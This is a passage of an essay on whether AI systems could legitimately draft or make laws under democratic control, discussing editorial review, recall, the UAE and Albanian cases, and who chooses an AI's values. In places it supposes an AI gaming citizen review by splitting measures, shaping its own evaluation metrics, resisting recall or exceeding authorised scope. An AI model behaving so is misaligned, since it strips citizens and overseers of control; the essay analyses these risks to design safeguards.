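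A democrat can reply that someone has to find out whether the people want an AI ruler, and that a general's word is not enough. To establish whether a people wants independence, Stilz recommends looking for majorities that persist over a series of high-turnout votes. Installing an AI ruler would seem to require at least as much evidence. The right to self-determination would then support deciding democratically how to be governed, even if it did not support deciding policies such as a fuel tax that way.

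People change their minds about who should govern them, and others are born who had no part in the choice. A people that adopts a king can be said to go on choosing him only if it could replace him peacefully. If a people gave up the power to recall an AI that governed it, it would have used its self-determination to end that of later generations. Daily consultation would not restore their self-determination because, as *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* notes, a benevolent monarch can hear his subjects' case and still give them no power over his decisions.

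These replies support a continuing power to choose and replace a government, which is less than an equal say in ordinary legislation. That power is compatible with an AI delegate making nearly all the laws, as long as citizens could really withdraw its mandate. Donahue and Kapelner ask for more, because a people that only renewed an AI's mandate every few years would achieve little through its laws, and its members would do little for one another by making them. But even if it is good for a people to do these things, a people entitled to make its own mistakes may be entitled to give them up.

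## AI-written policy under citizens' editorial control

An AI could draft every measure while citizens kept the power to contest, amend or reject its drafts. This would give them much more control than a vote every few years on whether to keep the AI. Pettit, whose theory of freedom requires citizens to control the state, uses the idea of editing to explain how they can control laws that other people write.

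### Authors and editors

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, prefers to think of democracy as a way of giving power to the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public policy, rather than as a way for a people to assert its collective will, as many do. By his standard, a government may fail by overlooking a good policy, or by adopting a bad one because a majority wants to favour itself or insiders have hidden what they are doing. Elections help to prevent oversights, since candidates compete to find policies that will appeal to voters. They do less to prevent self-serving policies, so people also need to be able to challenge particular decisions. In this account, representatives write the laws in the people's name, and individual citizens edit them through such challenges.

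Electing these authors also gives citizens some influence over what they write. Citizens would lose that influence if an AI did all the drafting and they could only amend or reject its drafts. If the AI never drafted a measure to protect tenants, for example, tenants would have nothing to amend. Citizens would therefore need a way to commission drafts, perhaps through an elected parliament that set the AI's agenda, or through petitions that required it to draft a measure for a stated purpose.

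Pettit prefers appointed officials for some roles, and he would put criminal sentencing under a commission that parliament ultimately controls. Even if lenient sentences work well overall, an offender who could have been in prison will eventually commit a horrific crime, and a politician can win votes by demanding harsher punishment. In the 1988 American presidential election, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime that Willie Horton committed while on leave from a prison there. Dukakis looked soft on crime even though the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere.

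An AI doesn't stand for election, so it might write better sentencing laws than politicians do. But a party could campaign against a lenient draft as easily as Bush campaigned against a lenient governor, and citizens' edits would then bring back the anger that Pettit wanted to keep out. His scheme offers some protection, because complaints go to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, which are separate from elected politicians. They assess whether shared public reasons support a measure, however many people dislike it.

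### From draft to law

To contest a law, people need grounds that others will recognise. Pettit thinks public debate filters out appeals to naked self-interest and to ideals that only some people share. The grounds that remain include general considerations, such as prosperity or the absence of special privileges, and complaints that others accept as reasonable, such as that a measure will make life difficult in rural areas. People also need a channel for complaints, and a forum that is independent of whoever wrote the law and can reverse the decision.

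Suppose an AI proposes closing small rural clinics at night and spending the money on ambulances. Under editorial control, the proposal might go through these steps.

1. Parliament has already set aims and limits, such as a rule that nobody may live more than forty minutes from emergency care. Pettit compares rules of this kind to a newspaper's guidelines for contributors, which save the editors from having to object to each article.
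2. The AI publishes its draft with the evidence for it, a list of who would lose, and the alternatives it rejected.
3. The people affected respond. The government also brings together a random sample of about 300 citizens to study the draft and give their opinion, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised.
4. The AI revises the draft and explains which objections it did not accept.
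5. Parliament amends the draft if it wishes, and votes on it.
6. A villager complains to a tribunal that the AI's travel times depend on a road that floods every winter. The tribunal suspends the closure in her valley while it investigates.
7. The tribunal upholds the measure, changes it or strikes it down, and any new draft has to comply with the ruling.

The tribunal could not rely on the AI alone to find out whether the road floods. Pettit requires the body that hears a complaint to be separate from whoever wrote the law, and a tribunal that got all its facts from the AI that wrote the law would be only formally independent.

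The vote in parliament gives every citizen's representative a say, but tribunals are easier for some people to use than for others. Pettit notes that when a measure helps many people a little and harms a few a lot, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily. An ambulance company that stood to lose a contract would probably send lawyers, while patients who would have had slightly better care would probably not notice. Citizens would then have very unequal power to edit policy, which is a serious fault if one values democracy for giving everyone an equal say. Publicly funded advocates could reduce the inequality, but they would have to choose which complaints to take up.

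Parliament might also struggle to keep up. If the AI drafted 1,000 measures a year, members would have to consider about four every working day. They might let drafts become law after sixty days unless somebody objected. But if hardly anyone read the drafts, the AI would in effect be making binding decisions. Parliament could require a vote on any measure that left an identifiable group worse off, but someone other than the AI would have to decide which measures those were.

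Konya and colleagues tried something similar in 2023 with policies for AI systems. Participants made statements and voted on one another's, and a language model drafted policies based on the statements that caused the least disagreement. Organisers selected some of the policies, experts refined them, participants gave reasons for and against them, and the public then voted on each one. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss several such projects and point out that the participants were like jurors, calmly debating questions that mostly did not affect them. People with a direct stake in the outcome, such as villagers about to lose a clinic, would be less willing to compromise.

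### What review costs when the AI is good

Review improves results only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that a good measure produces one unit of benefit and a harmful one does five units of harm. Suppose also that reviewers block half of the harmful measures and 3% of the good ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 measures when 20 are harmful and when only two are.

| | 20 harmful measures | 2 harmful measures |
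|---|---|---|
| Harmful measures stopped | 10 | 1 |
| Units gained by stopping them | 50 | 5 |
| Units lost by blocking good measures | about 29 | about 30 |
| Net effect of review | gain of about 21 | loss of about 25 |

With these figures, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 12 measures in 1,000 are harmful. The numbers are invented, but in general, as the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch, while the number of good measures that reviewers can wrongly block hardly changes. The case for editing then has to rest more on intrinsic reasons, such as citizens' claim to control the laws they live under.

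The example may even overestimate the reviewers, because it assumes that they still catch half of the harmful measures when the AI makes fewer mistakes. An improving AI would probably stop making obvious mistakes first, so the remaining harmful measures would look much like good ones. If reviewers caught only one in ten of these, review would gain one unit and still lose about 30.

Other changes would favour review. If a harmful measure did more than about 30 times as much harm as a good one did good, review would be worth keeping even when only two measures were harmful. This might be true of laws on nuclear weapons or epidemics. Amending a good measure also loses less than rejecting it. If the AI could correct a wrongly blocked measure and resubmit it, so that the country lost only a tenth of its value through delay, the loss would fall from about 30 units to three, which is less than the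 five that review gains. Reviewers could also consider only contested measures. If people contested 100, including both harmful ones, and reviewers erred at the same rate as before, they would block about three good ones. So a system that relies on complaints and amendments may lose very little, provided that the people a measure would harm notice in time.

Reviewers' mistakes might not affect everyone equally, though. If reviewers responded to public anger, they would tend to block measures that helped unpopular people. Even if they erred on only 3% of all proposals, those errors could include blocking most of the AI's proposals for shorter prison sentences, which would harm prisoners for the sake of a power that other citizens enjoyed.

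The need to find out whether the AI was still good would be a reason to monitor it closely, but not to let citizens block its drafts. Citizens' review might catch a rise in harmful measures from two to 20 that would otherwise go unnoticed, but auditors could also discover it by studying laws after they took effect.

### A veto that hardly anyone uses

If the AI drafted well, citizens might go for years without rejecting anything. Pettit's theory explains how they could still be in control. Newspaper editors, for example, have interventional control when they reject or change an article. They have inhibitory control when writers censor themselves because they expect objections. They have virtual control over the articles they leave alone, because they could have stopped them. In the last two cases the editors do nothing, but the paper would have been different if their views had been different.

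Republicans have a particular reason to accept that citizens have some control over laws they could reject but don't. They hold that a kindly master dominates his slave through a power he never uses, so it would be odd for them to deny that an unused power can give citizens control.

But citizens must be able to reject the AI's drafts in practice. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and hardly anyone believes that a king who disliked a bill could now stop it. Citizens could lose their veto in the same way, without any change in the constitution. They might stop reading the drafts, or become so used to the AI being right that they dismissed every objection as ignorance. There would then be no vetoes, but there might also be none if the AI were good, so citizens could not tell from the record whether they had a good AI or had lost control of it.

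Auditors could find out by submitting a few deliberately flawed drafts each year, with a safeguard to ensure that none became law. Some airports test screeners' attention in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. If reviewers noticed none of the flawed drafts, citizens would know that their veto did not work in practice.

Inhibitory control is harder to judge in an AI than in a journalist. A journalist who fears the editor may improve a weak argument or hide it. If engineers trained the AI to get its drafts accepted, it might learn to meet the villagers' needs, but it might also learn to split the closure of their clinic into five technical measures that nobody would think worth contesting. It could do this without hidden political aims. Lazar and Manuali similarly suspect that compromise statements written by language models may win approval because they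 are vague enough to obscure disagreement. A low rejection rate would therefore be a poor training target and an even poorer measure of whether citizens were content.

### Contesting what one cannot understand

So far I have assumed that the villager can understand the measure well enough to object to it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, doubts that people will always be able to. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and limit humans' role, whether or not humans have the final word. He thinks algocracy threatens legitimacy by reducing how much people take part in decisions and understand them.

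His main example is Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone can learn where things are. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space. This is more efficient, and workers can understand why the company does it, but they cannot find anything without the software's help. A statute book could become like this. If an AI made exceptions and cross-references wherever they did most good, the law might work better, but the villager would need another program to find out what the law on clinics was.

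Danaher thinks that if the state is to treat people as moral equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that produce a system's results, though not in very fine detail. Knowing roughly what the system is for and that it gets good results is not enough. He gives several reasons why this is difficult. Companies and governments keep their systems secret. Machine learning produces rules that programmers often cannot explain, and teams build new programs on top of old ones until nobody understands the whole. When computer scientists call a system interpretable, they often mean that other specialists can interpret it, but citizens need to be able to interpret it too.

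The problem is smaller for legislation than for, say, a program that picks people for tax audits, because the AI produces a text. Courts interpret statutes without knowing what each legislator was thinking, and an editor can correct an article without understanding the writer's brain. The villager can point out that the road floods without knowing how the AI works.

But she also needs to understand the case for the measure. Suppose the AI recommends closing the clinics because it has found a pattern in millions of medical records that nobody can put into words. She could not identify a mistake, and the tribunal could only ask whether the AI's forecasts were usually right. Since they are, she would lose every time, and the hearing would be a formality. Parliament could refuse all drafts whose justification people could not check. It would then refuse some good drafts, but without such a rule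 citizens could reject drafts only in general, with no way of telling which ones to reject.

Citizens might use other AI systems to help them read drafts and complaints, but this works only if the summaries are accurate. Lazar and Manuali describe an attempt to use language models to summarise public comments on AI policy for an American government agency, in which the models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. They also cite evidence that models tend to report what many people say and miss rare but important points. These findings date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well do better. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research from 2025 to support their warning that such summaries still often underrepresent minority viewpoints. This is a serious fault in a system of contestation, because the most valuable comment may come from the one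 person who knows that a road floods.

People seem able to recognise a good summary of their own opinions. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, which Lazar and Manuali discuss, 84% of participants said that a statement written with the help of GPT-4 captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder to please if the stakes were higher. Reviewing a law is also a different task, because someone who knows what she thinks about clinics may still miss how one paragraph of the law would affect her own clinic.

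Danaher thinks algorithms can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials would miss, and may be less biased than officials if designers are careful. He sees the loss of understanding as a harm to weigh against these benefits, and does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms. Editorial control can reduce that harm, but only for measures whose reasons people can follow.

### The case for keeping language models out of decisions

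Lazar and Manuali go further than Danaher and argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making. They value democracy for equal standing, popular control and civic virtue, but also because it gives losers a reason to accept defeat, leads people to change their minds when they meet their opponents, and draws on knowledge scattered among many people.

Their main argument is that people with conflicting interests can live together only if they settle their disputes by procedures that are fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities. Someone who loses a vote can see how she lost, but she can't if a language model weighs everyone's views and writes a compromise. Nobody can show her the rule the model applied, and running it again might produce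 a different result. Someone might also have manipulated it by hiding instructions in the text it read.

This is a strong objection to letting a model decide, but it is weaker against a model that only drafts. If parliament votes for the clinic closures, the villager has lost to a majority, and she can count the votes. The objection becomes strong again if parliament seldom changes the drafts. A budget is a compromise among thousands of claims, and members who approve it unchanged are accepting the AI's compromise. They would need time and staff to work out a different one.

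Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies need AI to suggest policies. In their view, open political debate will produce enough proposals, and compromises fail because interests conflict, not because nobody has thought of them. That may be true of disputes such as abortion, but it is hard to believe of medicine or public finance, where a better idea can leave almost everyone better off. If an AI's recommendations were much better than what voters choose, refusing even to look at its drafts would mean giving up much better policies to protect the vote.

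They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people discuss politics without deciding anything. Language models could moderate online discussions, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, translate official documents, and perhaps summarise consultations once researchers have worked out what a good summary is. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep models away from formal decisions, and propose using them to help far more people deliberate. They think AI should make information easier to find, but should not speed up the slow process of understanding opponents and reconsidering one's own views. Under editorial control, this would mean that citizens still need months to discuss a draft that AI could write in minutes.

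### AI in legislative drafting: the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates announced a programme in 2025 to use AI in writing and revising its laws. The system was still under development in November 2026, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of a speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. She said the government hoped to make it available the following year to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists. The system is meant to connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, identify gaps in the law, and draft proposals for specialists to review. It is also meant to monitor how laws are enforced and what effects they have. The government aims to make the legislative cycle up to 70% faster.

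In January the government, the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC had published a white paper on the system. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), a report by the state news agency, says the paper presents AI as an assistant to legislators, with humans deciding at every critical point. The plans for the rest of government are more ambitious. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in April 2026 the cabinet set a goal of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out tasks autonomously.

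The programme keeps humans in charge, but it doesn't give citizens editorial control. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, and officials and specialists will review the drafts. The system will collect the public's views, but that doesn't give the public the power to change the drafts. In a democracy, the same software could serve a parliament whose members answered to voters. Citizens would lose nothing if the 70% time saving came from faster searches of old statutes and checks for contradictions, but they would lose a good deal if it came from shorter consultation and debate.

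Al Bayan reports that Al Hammadi did discuss a right to object, using the example of an AI agent that processes trade licence applications. She said that applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and to contest a wrong or biased decision. That right would let applicants challenge how the agent applied the licensing law to them, but to be editors of the law, they would also need a way to challenge the law itself.

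## Delegating decisions to AI under equal popular control

Democracies already let unelected people make binding decisions without voters or parliament approving each one. Central banks can increase mortgage payments for millions of households by raising interest rates, judges can overturn laws, and food agencies can ban additives. Most democrats accept such bodies as long as elected politicians decide what they are for and can change them. An AI delegate would work similarly. Citizens would control it by setting its mandate and being able to revoke it, rather than by reviewing its decisions before they took effect, as they would under editorial control.

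### Choosing aims and finding means

Countries made central banks independent because politicians had a reason to stimulate the economy before an election and let the inflation come later. The banks are still subject to control. As Rost explains, they publish the minutes of their meetings, their governors answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. These checks work separately, so a bank whose minutes are hard to follow still has to answer to a legislative committee. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether inflation is on target.

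Christiano's theory of public equality supports this kind of delegation because it lets citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Similarly, a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go and lets him choose the route. If all politics worked like this, an AI that was very good at working out how to achieve citizens' aims would be an ideal delegate.

But people often care about how an aim is achieved, as well as which aim is chosen. If parliament tells an AI road agency to reduce road deaths, the agency could put cameras in every car, ban drivers over eighty or lower the speed limit, and each of these would burden different people in different ways. Suppose a lower limit would save 100 lives a year but add one minute a day to the driving time of each of ten million drivers. That is about 69 years of extra driving time for every life saved. An engineer can calculate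 this figure, but whether the lives are worth the time is a value judgment, and people who agree on the aim of safer roads will disagree about it.

Parliament could set limits in advance, such as banning cameras inside cars, but it could not foresee every means the AI might use. A better AI would more often think of means that nobody had considered. The agency could refer a decision back to parliament whenever the mandate left a question of value open, but someone would have to judge when that had happened. If the AI judged, it would control the limits of its own power, so a court or a committee would have to judge instead.

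Central banks make value choices too. Bringing inflation down quickly may put more people out of work than bringing it down slowly, and higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers. Democracies tolerate these choices because the banks' mandate is narrow and the results are easy to see. An AI delegate that made most of a country's laws would have a broad mandate, and its results would be harder to see.

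### Keeping the power in citizens' hands

A delegate's power remains the citizens' own if four conditions hold.

1. Citizens have an equal say in setting the mandate, directly or through representatives.
2. The delegate reports what it has done, and why, in terms that people can follow and check.
3. The mandate lapses after a fixed period unless citizens renew it.
4. Citizens can recall the delegate at any time and could manage without it.

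Any unequal power that politicians have over voters would carry over to the AI through the mandate they write for it. The reports need independent checking because, as Rost warns, a very capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Statisticians who answer to parliament could guard against this by choosing some of the measures only after the period under review.

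Renewal matters because it puts the burden on those who want the arrangement to continue. The Roman Republic gave a dictator full authority in an emergency, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him for refusing. Later emergency powers have tended to last much longer than intended.

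A right to object is weaker than a power of recall. In 2012 twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed European Union regulation on collective action by workers. The rules allowed the European Commission to proceed despite the objections. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

### An agency, a candidate and a personal bot

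These conditions apply differently to three designs.

| | AI agency with a fixed mandate | Elected AI official | Personal AI for each citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the mandate | Parliament | Voters, by choosing between candidates | Each citizen, for her own AI |
| What people must be able to follow | Results, and the trade-offs behind them | Its votes and its bargains | What their own AI gave away |
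| Who can end it | Parliament or a referendum | Voters, at an election or a recall vote | Each citizen for her own AI, but only a majority for the system |

The agency is the most familiar design and the easiest to control, as long as its mandate stays narrow. Rost describes three ways the mandate might grow. Legislators who see the AI do well in one field may give it another. The AI may exceed its powers in a pandemic or a banking crisis, and people grateful for the result may approve afterwards. The mandate's boundaries may also be vague, since a field like road safety involves alcohol, housing and working hours. Citizens could endorse each expansion and still end up with an arrangement they would never have voted for as a whole.

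Supporters of an elected AI official argue that it would not get tired, would be hard to bribe and could draw on far more information than a person. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do the job, which includes striking compromises, managing staff and sitting on committees. But he accepts that a more advanced agent might do all this better than most people.

Elections would also control an AI less well than they control a person. A politician who wants to keep her seat has a reason to serve her voters. An AI would have that reason only if its makers trained it to want re-election, and a system with a strong wish to stay in office would be dangerous. If the company that made the AI updated it a month after the election, voters could have a different representative from the one they elected, so the law would have to treat every significant update as a new candidate. One system could also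 stand in every constituency. If it won 400 seats, parliament would contain 400 copies of one member, and nobody in the majority would expose another's mistakes.

Hidalgo's personal bots would replace representatives. Citizens would train them by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would negotiate and approve laws. As Lechterman explains, the idea appeals to people who think countries elect politicians only because millions of citizens cannot meet and vote on everything. No official would have more power than anyone else, and a citizen could correct her bot whenever it misrepresented her.

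How well the bots would represent people depends more on whether they err in the same direction than on how often they err. Suppose that 52% of citizens support a bill and each bot has a 10% chance of voting against its owner's wishes. If the errors are random, they nearly cancel, and the bill passes with about 51.6% of the vote. But if only supporters' bots err, perhaps because one company built most of them and gave them the same bias, the bill gets 46.8% and fails. No citizen would notice this bias from her own bot's record, since even a supporter's bot would vote as she wished nine times in ten.

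Negotiation between bots could also hide from citizens what they had given up. To get a bus route, a villager's bot might trade away her opposition to a fuel tax. If she had made the same bargain herself, she would have known about it, but with millions of bots bargaining over thousands of clauses, nobody could tell her which concession had secured which benefit. Whoever designed the rules of negotiation would also have great power over the laws, so citizens would need an equal say in those rules as well as a bot each.

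Lechterman also expects the system to favour people with the education, time and motivation to train their bots well. He objects, too, that it leaves out public debate, in which people discover that some of their opinions are prejudices or mistakes. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly objects that even if AI correctly inferred citizens' judgements, people might not have formed them through informed discussion as equals. Hidalgo's bots could partly meet this objection by showing their owners the best opposing argument before each important vote. But if most people ignored the message, the laws would still rest largely on unexamined opinions.

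### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and a role in public procurement. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), it has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. AKSHI, the state's information agency, runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

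Diella is not legally a minister. The presidential decrees that formed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, and in October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. The Court published its reasons in November, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The judges described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet.

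The Court rejected the request to annul the decrees because they dealt with one person's responsibilities and set no general rules, and because the members of parliament had no standing to complain on behalf of other institutions. The ruling therefore did not endorse government by an AI minister. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

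Radio Nacional adds that the Court set general limits on AI in public administration. Technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to officials, and the competent official remains responsible for what a system does. Institutions must also supervise the system and be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated its data. On this view, an Albanian minister may use an AI adviser, but an AI delegate with powers of its own seems to be ruled out unless the law changes, and perhaps the constitution too.

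Diella's record provides little evidence of how well an AI would handle public contracts. At the United Nations in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), the prime minister said that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. But ABC Color cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that found Diella's role in tenders still unclear after almost a year. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Meanwhile, prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director in an inquiry into rigged tenders. There is no sign that anyone misused Diella itself, but whether it could be free of corruption, as promised, always depended on the people who ran it.

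### When recall is valid in law and empty in practice

A power of recall, like a veto over drafts, can lapse without anyone taking it away. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru whose policies everyone agrees are far better than the politicians'. Politicians begin to adopt its proposals and eventually stop writing their own. Years later one of them ignores its advice, the results are bad, and the public is furious. By then hardly anyone has recent experience of making policy without Landru, and voters decide in a referendum that it will make all policy from now on.

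Officials lose skills in the same way. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how a program's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The clerk who is supposed to check it ends up seldom overriding it, partly because the office discourages him and partly because he has forgotten how. Sorota's example is the Dutch system for monitoring welfare benefits, which contributed to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and to the government's resignation in 2021. Sorota supports the argument with only this example and does not measure how fast skills fade. The Dutch case also shows that voters and politicians can react strongly to a bad system, though in this case they did so only after the families had been harmed.

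Courts have tried to prevent this by keeping programs in an advisory role. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, if they received warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks such a rule can work while judges can still reach their own conclusions. If a program were nearly always right, and judges had grown up with it, the warnings might have very little effect.

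A government may keep an AI that has become worse than the alternative because replacing it would be too disruptive. Suppose that an AI runs the pension system, and that a human ministry would now do better by 3 units a year. Replacing the AI would do 20 units of harm, mostly through late and mistaken payments while new staff learned the work. The gains would exceed that harm in under seven years, but a government with four years until the next election would have gained only 12 units by the time people voted. It would probably keep the AI, as would the government after it, and replacement would become more disruptive as the last experienced staff retired.

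Citizens could keep their power to recall the AI usable by practising it. If one region in ten ran its services without the AI for two weeks a year, the country would find out whether its officials could still cope. It would give up only about 0.4% of the AI's advantage, assuming the benefits were spread evenly across regions and over the year. The law could also require a public copy of all the data and a second supplier able to take over. People would be tempted to drop these precautions if nothing had ever gone wrong.

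An AI might also resist recall or evade its limits. In 2026 developers reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, so nobody can assume that a delegate would accept recall. Rost considers why a far more capable system might accept it. It might have the right values, engineers might have built constraints it could not get round, or it might conclude that it governs better if people trust it. Nobody can yet rely on any of these. It would be safer to deny the AI the means to resist, such as control of the police, the banks or its own servers.

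Rost argues that if legislators cannot evaluate an AI's decisions at all, then published reasons, hearings and sanctions fail together, because each relies on somebody being able to tell good performance from bad. At a central bank, by contrast, bad minutes, a poor hearing and a weak appointments process are separate faults. In the test case citizens can still assess results, so the safeguards would not all fail. But a mistake in energy or population policy may take decades to appear, whereas people can judge the results of a pension system within a few years.

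### Authorising what one does not understand

Slater argues that citizens can authorise a decision only if they understand something about it. In his example, which is close to Stilz's hiring committee, an employer can feel wronged if her assistant buys new office furniture without asking, even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide everything, she would have no such complaint, but something would still be missing from her part in running the office.

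Slater explains what is missing by appealing to autonomy. On the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by that decision in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. Their lives must recognisably result from their own choices, and they must be liable for the consequences. Slater applies this to whole peoples and concludes that authorisation must be regular, because one choice made long ago doesn't make anyone autonomous. It must also be informed, because people can hardly be responsible for policies they know nothing about.

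A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would therefore not be enough. Frequent votes would not be enough either if Landru could give no reasons for its policies. Slater thinks citizens need AI that can explain why it chooses one policy over another. Not everyone has to follow the AI's own explanation, because some citizens can explain it to the rest, as journalists do with a budget.

It is hard to say how much understanding is enough. Most voters could not explain how a central bank chooses an interest rate, yet few would say that the bank lacks authorisation. Slater allows that in some contexts it may be enough for the public to indicate a general direction. If so, the public could authorise an AI without following its reasoning, provided that they understood its mandate and results. If he required more than this, he would have to say that much of ordinary government also lacks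 authorisation. His argument also assumes that a group's autonomy resembles a person's, which he admits is controversial, and it faces the familiar problem of citizens who are outvoted.

It matters why citizens cannot follow an AI's reasons, and Rost distinguishes reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. A patient reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, and better tools may make the reasoning of many AI systems possible to follow too. Limiting an AI delegate to reasons that people can follow would sacrifice some of its advantage, as it would under editorial control. Citizens could accept that loss on questions of value, where they want to know why, and rely on results for technical questions. But many technical decisions also involve a question of value, as with the speed limit.

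### Who chooses the AI's values

No mandate covers everything, so an AI delegate would have to fall back on values its makers gave it. Researchers call the task of making AI systems act on the right values "alignment". Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the question of what those values should be from the engineering problem of instilling them. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers or give it a written list of principles. Either method can use values chosen by philosophers or by the public, even though the first sounds democratic and the second sounds like rule by experts.

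Democratic input might lead to better values, which would be an instrumental reason for it. Steingrüber and Baum are more interested in whether it would be wrong to leave people out of the choice even if experts chose good values. They think the most promising argument concerns coercion. If a shopping assistant refuses to order meat because its designers disapprove of eating meat, the designers are using the assistant to impose their values on the customer. To show that this justifies democratic input, supporters of the argument must establish four claims.

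1. An AI's values can coerce the people who use it.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified without some special justification.
3. Democratic input can supply that justification.
4. Leaving the choice to experts cannot prevent or justify the coercion.

The first claim is doubtful for most products. A customer who can easily use another assistant, or go to the butcher herself, is no more coerced than someone whose local shop sells only vegan food. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts could avoid coercion without asking the public, as long as people could choose between AI systems with different values. People would not have that choice if an AI set government policy. Drivers could not switch to another AI's fuel tax, and the police would enforce the existing one. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI delegate than for the products its supporters usually discuss.

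The second claim starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and no one can prove who is right. Steingrüber and Baum point out that anyone so uncertain about values might also doubt that coercion is wrong. Supporters can answer that people may be surer that coercion is wrong than they are of most other moral claims.

The fourth claim is harder to defend. Experts could use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the option with the best weighted total. Suppose they give a 60% weight to a theory on which closing a rural clinic gains 10 units of value, and 40% to one on which it loses 20. The total is minus 2, so the clinic stays open. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total is plus 1, so the clinic closes. The villagers could reasonably ask who chose the weights. The experts can apply the rule once they have the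 numbers, but the rule gives them no better claim than anyone else to supply those numbers.

One problem with the third claim is that rules for a fair vote already rest on the assumption that people should count equally, which somebody might reject. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to guide an AI. Majority voting would produce fuller guidance, but it would impose the majority's values on everyone else. Democratic input can therefore at most justify coercion, not remove it, and only if an equal say gives people who lose the vote a reason to accept the result, as Christiano and Viehoff argue. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation.

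### Whether a majority may give up recall for good

Suppose a country has used an AI delegate for thirty years with excellent results, and 80% of voters want to make the arrangement permanent. Philosophers have long discussed whether a person may sell himself into slavery, which is a similar question. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Stuart Mill all said he may not, for different reasons.

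Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can't transfer power they do not have. Nobody has the right to destroy his own life, which belongs to God, so nobody can give a master that right. Locke also held that a legislature has its power on trust from the people and may not hand it to anyone else, so on his view parliament could not install an AI ruler by an ordinary law. The people could choose a new kind of legislature, which might conceivably be an AI, but they would always keep the power to remove it if it betrayed their trust. Someone who does not share Locke's religious premise needs another reason to think that people cannot give up this power.

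Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot hand over its power to rule itself. He thought that people who give up their freedom also give up responsibility for what they do, and that a contract in which one side surrenders everything is void. Even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Rousseau added that a people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people. But he also denied that citizens could let representatives make their laws, so anyone who accepts parliaments can't rely on his argument. He did allow citizens to appoint and dismiss the officials who carry out the laws, and an AI could do the work of those officials.

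Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, in *On Liberty* (1859), fits democracy best. We respect a person's choices because her freedom matters, but by selling herself she gives up all later use of that freedom, so it cannot be a reason to enforce the sale. Similarly, we respect a referendum on AI rule because the people have a claim to govern themselves, and that claim cannot support a decision to give up self-government.

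A defender of AI rule could object that citizens would not be slaves, since they would still choose their work, friends and religion, and that people already make other choices they can't undo, such as having children. Mill's argument is indeed weaker against a permanent AI that controls only the water supply, because the people would still govern everything else. It applies fully only when the AI takes over all lawmaking, or enough of it to control which decisions are left to the people.

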